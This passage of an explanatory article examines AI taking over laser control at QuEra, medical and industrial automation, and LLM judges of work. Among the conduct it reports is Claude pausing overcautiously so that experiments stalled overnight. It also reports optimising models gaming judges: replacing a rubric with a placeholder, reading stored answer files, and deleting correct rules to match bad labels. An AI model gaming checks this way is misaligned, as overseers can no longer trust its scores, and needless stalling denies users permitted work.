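QuEra's engineers set the scope of the work, reviewed it and decided what would count as proof. The company writes that they reviewed every step, but this can hardly mean that someone approved each trial as it happened, since the agent worked through the night. Evgeny Ostroumov, the laser specialist on the project, more than once stopped the agent from pursuing leads that looked right but were wrong. The MIT agent had a similar weakness when it accepted a bad scan. QuEra does not describe or count these false leads, so nobody outside the company can tell how good the controller would have been without Ostroumov.

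The agent also erred by being too cautious. According to the elmerdata.ai essay, Claude often stopped for confirmation before even slightly risky actions, and some experiments paused overnight because nobody was there to answer. QuEra preferred this to an agent with too little caution, which is reasonable when the delay means losing a night on a testbed.

### What the tests showed

QuEra tested the controller on seven classes of induced disturbance, with 100 timed trials of each.

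| | Correct lock restored | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hand-written script | About 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Controller written by Claude | 695 of 700 trials (99.3%) | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds if the wavelength had not changed, about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults |
| Human expert | No figure given | 5 to 10 minutes |

The controller never reported a wrong mode as a success, which matters more than its speed. A slow recovery takes some machine time, but an undetected wrong lock can ruin every calculation that follows. QuEra attributes all five misses to one condition of the test rig, not to the program's logic. Each time, the controller reported that it had not succeeded, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. A customer would still count these misses, whatever their cause, because the laser was unavailable.

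The 99.3% success rate was measured on faults that engineers chose to induce, so it may not hold for the mix of faults in daily service. The laser also hopped modes spontaneously 43 times over the weeks of the pilot, in a working laboratory where people walk past, and the system recovered every time. This supports the main result, although mode hops are only one kind of fault, and earlier versions of the program may have handled some of them.

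The final check is only as accurate as the wavelength reference it uses. If that instrument drifted, the controller would bring the laser to the wrong wavelength and report success every time. As with the damaged weight in the pharmacy, there would be no warning, and rereading the program would not reveal the fault. Anyone who relies on the controller should check the reference separately, on a schedule.

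All of these results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. The trials took place on the testbed, although QuEra's press release describes Claude's work on "the laser system in a QuEra quantum computer". eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* reports that QuEra now aims to move the recovery system to live processors. A live machine may have other sources of vibration, heat and electrical noise. It also has a computation in progress, which may be lost even if the system recovers within a few seconds.

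### Tuning, where the AI stays in the loop

QuEra has not yet removed the AI from tuning the lock, which is a separate task from restoring it. Tuning determines how much noise remains in the light and how often the lock drops. The twelve parameters affect one another, so a specialist cannot optimize them one at a time. Claude chose a combination, measured the result and used it to choose the next combination. QuEra plans to package this workflow as a standalone tool as well.

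After every adjustment, the agent recalculated the full noise spectrum, which shows the noise level at each frequency. It ran roughly 12,500 evaluations, none of which caused a mode hop. Whenever a setting dropped the lock, the system detected this and reverted the setting. Such a search is practical only because each mistake did little harm and rollback was automatic.

The chosen settings cut residual frequency noise by a factor of five and held the lock without dropping through an unattended run of about 19 hours. The lock had previously dropped 1.6 times an hour, a rate that would have meant about 30 drops over the same run. Digital Trends reports a larger, roughly tenfold reduction in noise, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. The elmerdata.ai essay suggests that the two figures may describe different quantities, since the tenfold figure refers to the error signal inside the feedback loop.

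A loop's own error signal is a poor measure of its performance, because the loop minimises that signal and can do so partly by copying its sensor's noise onto the light. QuEra therefore also measured the light with an instrument outside the loop, which the optimisation could not influence, and compared the agent's settings with an experienced specialist's manual tune.

The manual tune and the agent's settings were indistinguishable across most of the measured band. But at a resonance near 220 kHz, the manually tuned loop added noise, making the light worse there than with no lock at all. This typically happens when corrections arrive too late and reinforce the disturbance they should cancel. The instruments that a specialist normally watches don't show this resonance. The agent's settings suppressed it roughly a thousandfold, and a measure related to linewidth, the spread of frequencies in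 the light, fell from 58 to 21 kHz.

This comparison is the most convincing part of the tuning work, but it supports a more modest claim than the fivefold or tenfold figures do. Claude matched a specialist over most of the band and corrected one defect. QuEra concludes that the automated procedure cannot miss such a defect because it scores the whole spectrum every time, but this is true only of defects that appear as noise within the range the procedure measures.

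The wider measurement also contributed to the result. A specialist who looked at the full spectrum might have found the resonance, and a conventional optimiser, such as the Bayesian ones used at accelerators, might have searched the twelve parameters just as well. QuEra reports neither comparison. It reports that Claude tuned the laser at a second operating wavelength in one unattended night, left the lock about ten times quieter than before and passed every acceptance test. The first campaign took weeks, but it also produced the safety limits and the map of influential parameters that the second could use.

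### Comparing a fixed controller with a live agent

| | Fixed controller | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the next action | Follows rules that engineers can read | Comes from a language model at each step |
| The same readings on two occasions | Lead to the same action | May lead to different actions |
| A fault unlike those in testing | Gets an existing recovery, which may fail | May get a new response, which may be wrong |
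| A new version of the AI model | Changes nothing | Calls for new tests |

The biggest advantage of the fixed controller is that test results apply to the program that runs in service. QuEra ran its 700 trials on the same program it intends to install. With a live agent, a laboratory tests some sessions and hopes later ones will be similar. Even the best model in the Beijing quantum team's comparison followed a new procedure fully in only five of six sessions. The elmerdata.ai essay warns against treating results from an agent that develops a program as evidence about an agent that runs the equipment. The relock figures are therefore weak evidence of how Claude would perform if it handled each fault live.

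Engineers can read every rule in the controller, but this helps less than it first appears, because a program that covers hundreds of failure cases takes time to understand, particularly for people who did not write it. Rules that look sensible can also fail on the hardware, which is why QuEra needed trials as well as review. Reading the program helps most after a failure, when an engineer can trace the problem to a specific branch and correct it, which nobody can do with a language model.

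QuEra criticized its old script for handling only the failures its authors had listed. The new controller has the same limit in principle, although Claude's list is much longer and comes from experiments on the laser instead of from memory. The controller will probably misclassify a new kind of fault and run the wrong recovery. The wavelength check should then make the failure visible and bring in a person. So a fixed controller does not need to anticipate every fault, provided that its final check works for the ones nobody anticipated.

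A live agent is more useful than a fixed controller when the work keeps changing, as with a new chip whose behaviour nobody can predict. But it can still improvise badly. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude kept treating errors from foaming samples as a software problem until researchers corrected it. Equipment also needs protection from agents that write and run their own code, for as long as those agents operate. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes a system from Duke University and the National Quantum Laboratory that puts a safety gate between such an agent and a trapped-ion experiment's hardware.

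With a fixed controller, most of the risk from the AI falls in the development phase. Claude could try thousands of settings because the laser was on a testbed, where a dropped lock harmed nobody. QuEra calls this physical training ground the pilot's single biggest enabler. To copy the method, an organisation needs a place where it can cause realistic faults on purpose and a trustworthy way to tell whether each recovery worked. A pharmacy could do this with a spare balance and a second set of weights, but a hospital cannot induce tumours to test a screening program, and a chemical plant cannot rehearse its worst failures while it is running.

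As lasers wear and engineers replace parts, a threshold that the controller uses to separate two kinds of fault may also stop working. The controller will not adapt by itself, so someone has to notice when failed recoveries become more common, decide whether to repair the hardware or revise the controller, and repeat the tests after any revision. QuEra could bring Claude back for that, but it would again need a laser specialist to judge Claude's work.

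## How far has AI taken over where patients or large plants are at stake?

Hospitals and chemical plants rarely have a testbed like QuEra's, so AI has reached them through clinical trials, simulators and, in Utah, a state agreement not to enforce certain licensing rules. AI or automatic control now adjusts insulin doses, distillation valves and cooling equipment without a person approving each change. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, AI set how many radiologists read each image, but the radiologists still chose which women to call back. Utah plans to let an AI system renew prescriptions on its own, but in spring 2026 a clinician still had to authorise each renewal.

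Only the Utah system runs on generative AI and converses with people. The others are purpose-built algorithms with fixed sets of inputs and outputs. A hospital can test one version of such an algorithm on thousands of mammograms and count the errors. Good results in mammography are no evidence that a chatbot will question patients well, because patients can type anything into a chat window.

### Breast screening in Sweden

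European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Transpara, a commercial program, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images, but the radiologists were told to look at the image first and turn on the marks at the end.

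Transpara removed the second reading for about 92% of the women in its group. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so it never cleared a woman by itself, and it could not recall anyone either. Radiologists often overruled it. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. They include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

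| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% cut in readings and the rise in cancers found at screening are well established, but the fall in interval cancers is not. The news site ecancer reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it, and it narrowly did so. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes that the 12% fall was not statistically significant.

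The improvement in sensitivity needs some care too. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening found 338 and 262 cancers, so sensitivity was 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% with AI and 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% in the other group. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If some of those would never have harmed the women, the higher sensitivity overstates the benefit. Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that most of them mattered, because 53 of the 76 were invasive and low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. However, the AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. These numbers are too small to show whether the program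 misses them.

A software fault in the trial left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, but the failure was visible, and radiologists gave these examinations the ordinary reading. A wrongly low score on an image that contains a tumour is harder to notice, because only one radiologist then reads the image, and the score may reassure them. The designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, so that they would recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. A wrong score therefore makes a radiologist more likely to misjudge the image, and the mistake may go undiscovered for up to two years.

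Gommers and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may consider adopting the method. The evidence is strong for this version of Transpara, used with one make of mammography machine and by Swedish radiologists, who recall few women by international standards. The benefit also depends on how radiologists work with the system. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a smaller difference than in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the system and come to trust it more. A clinic that is just starting to use AI might therefore see less benefit. After years of use, its radiologists may lose skill.

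### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system can change a dose every few minutes, usually while the patient is doing something else. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the flow of insulin. Control-IQ, a widely used program, receives a reading every five minutes and predicts glucose about half an hour ahead. It can raise, lower or suspend the background flow, and give an extra correction dose at most once an hour. The patient can switch it off and take over dosing at any time.

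Control-IQ is a fixed controller, like QuEra's relock program, and not an AI agent. Brown and colleagues (2019) tested it with 168 participants in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Among those who used it, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. The comparison group, which had sensors and pumps without this automation, stayed at 59%. The difference is about two and a half hours a day.

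*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) extends the method to type 2 diabetes. It followed 319 adults for 13 weeks. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over the preceding months, fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with automated delivery and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. The trial was too short to show whether automated delivery reduces complications that take years to develop.

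Patients usually still have to tell the pump before a meal how much carbohydrate they are about to eat, because insulin delivered under the skin lowers glucose more slowly than food raises it. They also replace the sensor and tubing and answer alarms. They carry sugar in case their glucose drops, because no program can remove insulin that the pump has already delivered.

If the sensor signal disappears, Control-IQ returns to the background insulin rate that the patient and doctor set in advance. This fallback is sensible but does not help when the tubing is blocked. The program then increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body, and the patient can become dangerously ill within hours. The one case of ketoacidosis (a build-up of acids in the blood from lack of insulin) in the 2019 trial followed a failure of this kind. The glucose readings show that something is wrong, but a person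 has to change the tubing.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The office published its contract with Doctronic as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although both had signed it the previous October. The contract runs for twelve months, and the state can extend it once by up to twelve more.

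The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Its main options are therefore to renew the prescription or pass the case to a doctor.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The system checks the label against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether she has side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system. Axios' *Utah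 permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) adds that a patient the system turns down can get a free video consultation.

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

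The company's founders described the first phase differently to Fortune (2026), as 250 renewals in each category of medication. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug, so doctors could complete the first phase without seeing any renewals for many of the drugs. If "category" means the nine drug classes on the list, the founders' version would cover about 2,250 renewals.

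### The evidence behind the Utah pilot

Doctronic's best-known figure, 99.2% agreement with doctors, comes from 500 urgent-care video consultations in which the company compared the AI's treatment plan with the clinician's. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of those cases. Urgent-care patients arrive with new complaints, so the study provides very little evidence of how well the system would detect an unnoticed kidney problem in someone who feels well and is renewing a blood-pressure drug. A state spokesperson nevertheless told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases.

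The pilot's results are limited so far. After about three months, an update on the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic analysed the cases in which a clinician disagreed with the system and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. These results come from the first phase, when a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, so they don't show what happens when nobody checks beforehand.

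Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live, and they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This reply addresses the board's concern about the pilot's first phase but not its third.

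The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*, issued in May (2026), makes a better argument. Doctors do not always reassess patients as thoroughly as the board describes. A covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without any doctor's approval. It is therefore unfair to compare the AI with an ideal that ordinary care does not meet. But the memorandum acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and missing information matters most in long-term illness.

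Doctronic's main outside source, Surescripts, shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed. A full medical record may also show declining kidney function, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It reasoned that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

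That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. The office also proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file, and that those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also says that a dispensing record lacks thyroid tests and, for metformin, kidney tests, yet metformin and levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone) are both on the October list. These proposals would make the pilot safer, but they also suggest that the board was right to object to how the state had vetted it.

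Doctronic told Fortune that it carries a malpractice policy covering the AI and that the policy holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and not apply the cap to renewals. The agreement leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy, but, as the law professor Michelle Mello points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, courts have not yet settled who is responsible. Until they do, the policy gives patients some reassurance that a successful claim would be paid, but they can't know whether a claim would succeed.

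When the system detects that it is uncertain, the patient is referred to a doctor and loses some time. A wrong approval is more serious. The patient keeps taking a drug she should have stopped, possibly for 90 days, and she and the pharmacist may not notice. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but it will learn of harm largely through complaints. Utah has also approved a second company, and Mello warns that allowing one narrow use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use.

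### A distillation column and a data centre

Operators of factories and data centres can hand control to AI more freely, because an error that stays within the equipment's limits usually wastes energy but doesn't hurt anyone. A serious error at a chemical plant could still cause a fire or a toxic release.

In March 2022, the Japanese control-systems maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that an AI had controlled part of a working plant for 35 days. It had to hold the liquid in a distillation column at the right level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible. Ordinary automatic control had not managed this, so operators had been setting the valves by hand. The AI read the plant's sensors and set the valves itself. It had first learned to do this on a simulator through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which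 actions bring the best results.

In March 2023, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, announced that they had formally adopted the system after running it for nearly a year. They reported that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. The plant's existing control system stayed in place, and operators could go back to setting the valves themselves. In 2025, Yokogawa announced another installation at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa calls these systems "AI agents", but they are purpose-built controllers that don't use language models.

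Google's data centres went through a similar change. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a system of neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators applied the settings that system recommended, but by 2018 a newer version was applying them directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes how the newer system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effect of possible actions and chose those that would save the most energy within the safety limits.

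The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. The AI also discarded actions it had low confidence in, and operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. Operators kept the system to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. DeepMind reported average savings of around 30%.

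A later test, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022), found smaller savings of 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. These are still useful, but a company cannot assume it will match Google's results in its own building. Both Yokogawa and Google also have an interest in the technology behind the figures they report. Their announcements give running times and savings but omit how often operators had to step in, the information another plant would most need before reducing its staff.

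### Where the pattern breaks

These systems all have a narrow range of action and some form of safe fallback, but how often they get feedback varies widely. This suggests that they didn't all succeed for the same reasons.

| | What the AI can change | How soon an error shows | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Number of readers, marks on the image | Up to two years for a missed cancer | Ordinary double reading |
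| Insulin | Flow of insulin, within limits | Minutes to hours | Pre-set rate, then the patient |
| Prescriptions | Renew or refer | Weeks or months, if at all | A doctor |
| Distillation | A few valves | Minutes to hours | Existing controls and operators |
| Cooling | Equipment settings, within limits | Minutes to hours | Ordinary control rules |

Insulin delivery, distillation and cooling fit the pattern best, and they are the cases where the machine acts without human approval. Mammography does not fit because its feedback is so slow. The Swedish trial made up for this by leaving the decision to recall with radiologists and by following both groups until the missed cancers had time to appear.

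Utah's pilot also lacks quick feedback, but its later phases would let drugs be dispensed without a doctor's prior approval, and it has no comparison group. Doctors who review a sample of the AI's decisions can catch errors that are visible in the patient's file, but they work from the same file as the AI, so they would miss a kidney problem that isn't recorded there.

Limiting what the system can do offers less protection here than in a data centre. The system can only renew a prescription or refer the case to a doctor, but the October list included both vitamin E and flecainide, and mistakenly renewing flecainide is far more dangerous. Relying on a doctor as the fallback has a similar weakness, because the doctor can take over only if the system refers the case or someone notices the mistake.

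Utah could get much better evidence before the third phase by randomly assigning willing patients to AI or ordinary renewal, then contacting both groups after a few months and checking their lab results and hospital visits. This would cost more than counting complaints and delay the savings in doctors' time. But most of the drugs are for long-term conditions, so a few extra months of review would be short compared with the years many patients will take them.

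## Can AI take over the checking of work?

In the third phase of Utah's pilot, doctors would review only 5% to 10% of the prescription renewals each month. A second AI model could read the rest. Language models already grade contracts, computer code and chatbot answers, and researchers call a model that does this a judge. A judge can read everything and may catch most defects. But other models tend to miss the same defects, so adding a second judge gives less protection than it seems to.

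### How experts calibrate a judge

Experts first write a rubric, which sets out the criteria for each mark. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a criterion such as "high quality" leaves each reader to set the standard. A better rubric names things that two experts can check independently, such as whether the work does everything requested and meets the stated constraints.

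The experts then independently label a sample of work. Where they disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, so they revise it and label fresh items. The model scores the labelled items, and engineers compare its marks with the experts' marks, change its instructions and run it again. They run the final test on items that were not used in the revisions.

The pharmacy technician follows much the same loop with her balance, using a reference weight where the engineers use experts' labels. But experts can disagree about a label, so engineers need to know how well the experts agree with one another before they treat a mismatch between the model's output and the labels as the model's error.

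### Why 95% agreement can be worthless

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the experts give the same mark. On a numerical scale, engineers also use the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts'. If a judge gives 4, 3 and 5 where the experts gave 4, 2 and 3, the errors are 0, 1 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 1.

Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for the agreement that would arise by chance:

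κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 calibration records, of which 950 are sound and 50 contain a mistake. A judge that passes every record agrees with the experts on 95% of them but catches none of the mistakes. The expected agreement is how often the judge and the experts would both pass or both reject a record if their verdicts were unrelated, which is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0.

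A second judge flags 40 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly flags 57 correct records. It agrees with the experts on 93.3% of the records, less than the useless judge does, but its kappa is about 0.51. A pharmacist who compared the two judges by exact agreement would choose the useless one.

The gap between exact agreement and kappa is also large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges on a benchmark of chatbot answers, where 85% exact agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

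Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly all items belong in one category. The agreement expected by chance is then so high that a few disagreements push kappa to zero or below. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of marks for the form of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a judge of coding agents had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.02 on another that rarely occurred.

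Jarmak recommends also reporting the share of defects the judge catches and the share of sound work it wrongly flags. For the second pharmacy judge, these are 80% and 6%. Neither figure depends on how common defects are, but the test must include enough defects to measure the first. A random sample of 100 pharmacy records would contain only about five mistakes, so experts should deliberately add more.

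How high kappa needs to be depends on the purpose. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) sensibly compares the judge's kappa with the values that experts reach among themselves. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies with a median agreement of 0.83. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

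An average can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### Six rounds with a judge of computer code

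*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of work with ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine covered legal and commercial documents, and one covered code quality. Typically, one model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions, and the system kept the changes that raised the agent's score, which depended at least partly on an LLM judge.

Only the code suite had numerical marks that allowed a close comparison. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi worked for six rounds to try to bring the judge's marks closer to the reference marks.

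| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum mark for code with server memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum mark for leaks in user-interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, then the mark | 51.9% | 0.57 |

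Four rounds of better instructions barely changed agreement. It rose only when the judge had to write its reasons before its mark rather than after. Wahi concludes that constraints work better than advice. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The difference between 46.3% and 51.9% is three exact matches out of 54 directories (25 versus 28), and each round ran only once.

The reference marks have a weakness too. Senior engineers marked only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them marked the other 39. The final judge matched the engineers on 12 of the 15 (80%), but engineers had also used those 15 to tune it. That leaves only 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%. The judge was probably overfitted to the 15 examples, but some of the drop may come from errors in the imitating model's marks.

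Some of the judge's mistakes were serious. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service with a memory leak that would crash it under sustained load, while the human expert gave it 1. It also gave 4 to a library that silently discarded every error, and in its written reasons it praised this as defensive programming.

### What happens when a system optimises for the judge's approval

A judge's mistakes do more damage when another program is optimizing the score. In an early version of Wahi's system, a model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unusable, and the software filled in a 3 for every missing mark. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken version and kept it until a person noticed.

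In a suite of 47 contract cases, agents found stored answers in their workspace and scored 100%. Agents with the same instructions but no access to the answer files scored 68.1%. One case exposed the cheating because its reference answer was wrong in a way no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

The revised system also has fixed checks that no judge can overrule. Ordinary software limits the size of each change and verifies the output format. It then runs the suite again and restores the old instructions if the score has dropped. These checks stopped or reversed 13 of about 50 rounds of changes. A reviewing model had approved six of the 13, which then made the results worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

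Rerunning the suite doesn't help if the reference answers are wrong. In one case, a data error had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The optimising model deleted correct tax rules from an agent's instructions to match those labels, which made the agent worse but raised its score.

All the models came from one family, and outsiders cannot rerun the private systems. Wahi's failures are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

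### NewsBench and the limits of expert labels

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) took more care over their labels in *NewsBench*, where they wanted to judge chatbots' answers about political news. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards. Other specialists helped refine the standards and labelled examples, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team tuned its judges on one set of examples and tested them on another.

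Wilde and colleagues measured agreement among the experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. They scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Both measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Question | Test items (approx.) | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1, averaged over categories) |
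|---|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 150 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Does a state control the outlet? | 150 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Does evidence support the claim? | 300 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 160 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Surprisingly, the experts agreed much more about neutrality than about facts. They followed a flowchart to judge neutrality, but when checking facts they had to decide how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" had openly criticised the UN Security Council's structure. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how clearly the rules settle a case, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could define neutrality differently.

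The fact-checking judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. This suggests that the experts' labels are unreliable too. But the fact-checkers reviewed only claims the judge had rejected, so the review could improve the judge's record but could not reveal false claims it had wrongly accepted.

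### Two checkers that fail together

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of defects. If they fail on exactly the same items, both miss 10% and the second checker adds nothing. In general,

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, 5.5% of defects get past both.

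Correlations of this size occur among the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

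n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges and did no better than its best member. Human annotators also share errors, but less, and Kohli's corresponding figure for them was 5.8 independent judges.

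The same problem arises when one checker passes its doubtful cases to another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a cheap classifier as the first checker and language models as the second. On the classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. Even with ideal settings, combining them gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

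### When the judge and the agent come from one family

A model checking work may also favour output from its own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models scored the handling of customer complaints, and each showed its largest bias towards its own family, although the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds a similar preference in medical evaluation. Judges' preference for their own model was slightly weaker when they could see who had written the work, so hiding authorship does not solve the problem.

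An AI judge may give a related model a high mark because that model's work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple comparisons did not separate bias from real differences in quality. NewsBench has the same problem. Its fact-checking judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also one of the four chatbots tested. GPT-5.5 came first, with no false claims in 91.1% of its answers, against 75.4% for the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 may be more accurate, or the judge may accept claims that its own models would make. Wilde and colleagues could help settle this by reporting the judge's errors separately for each chatbot.

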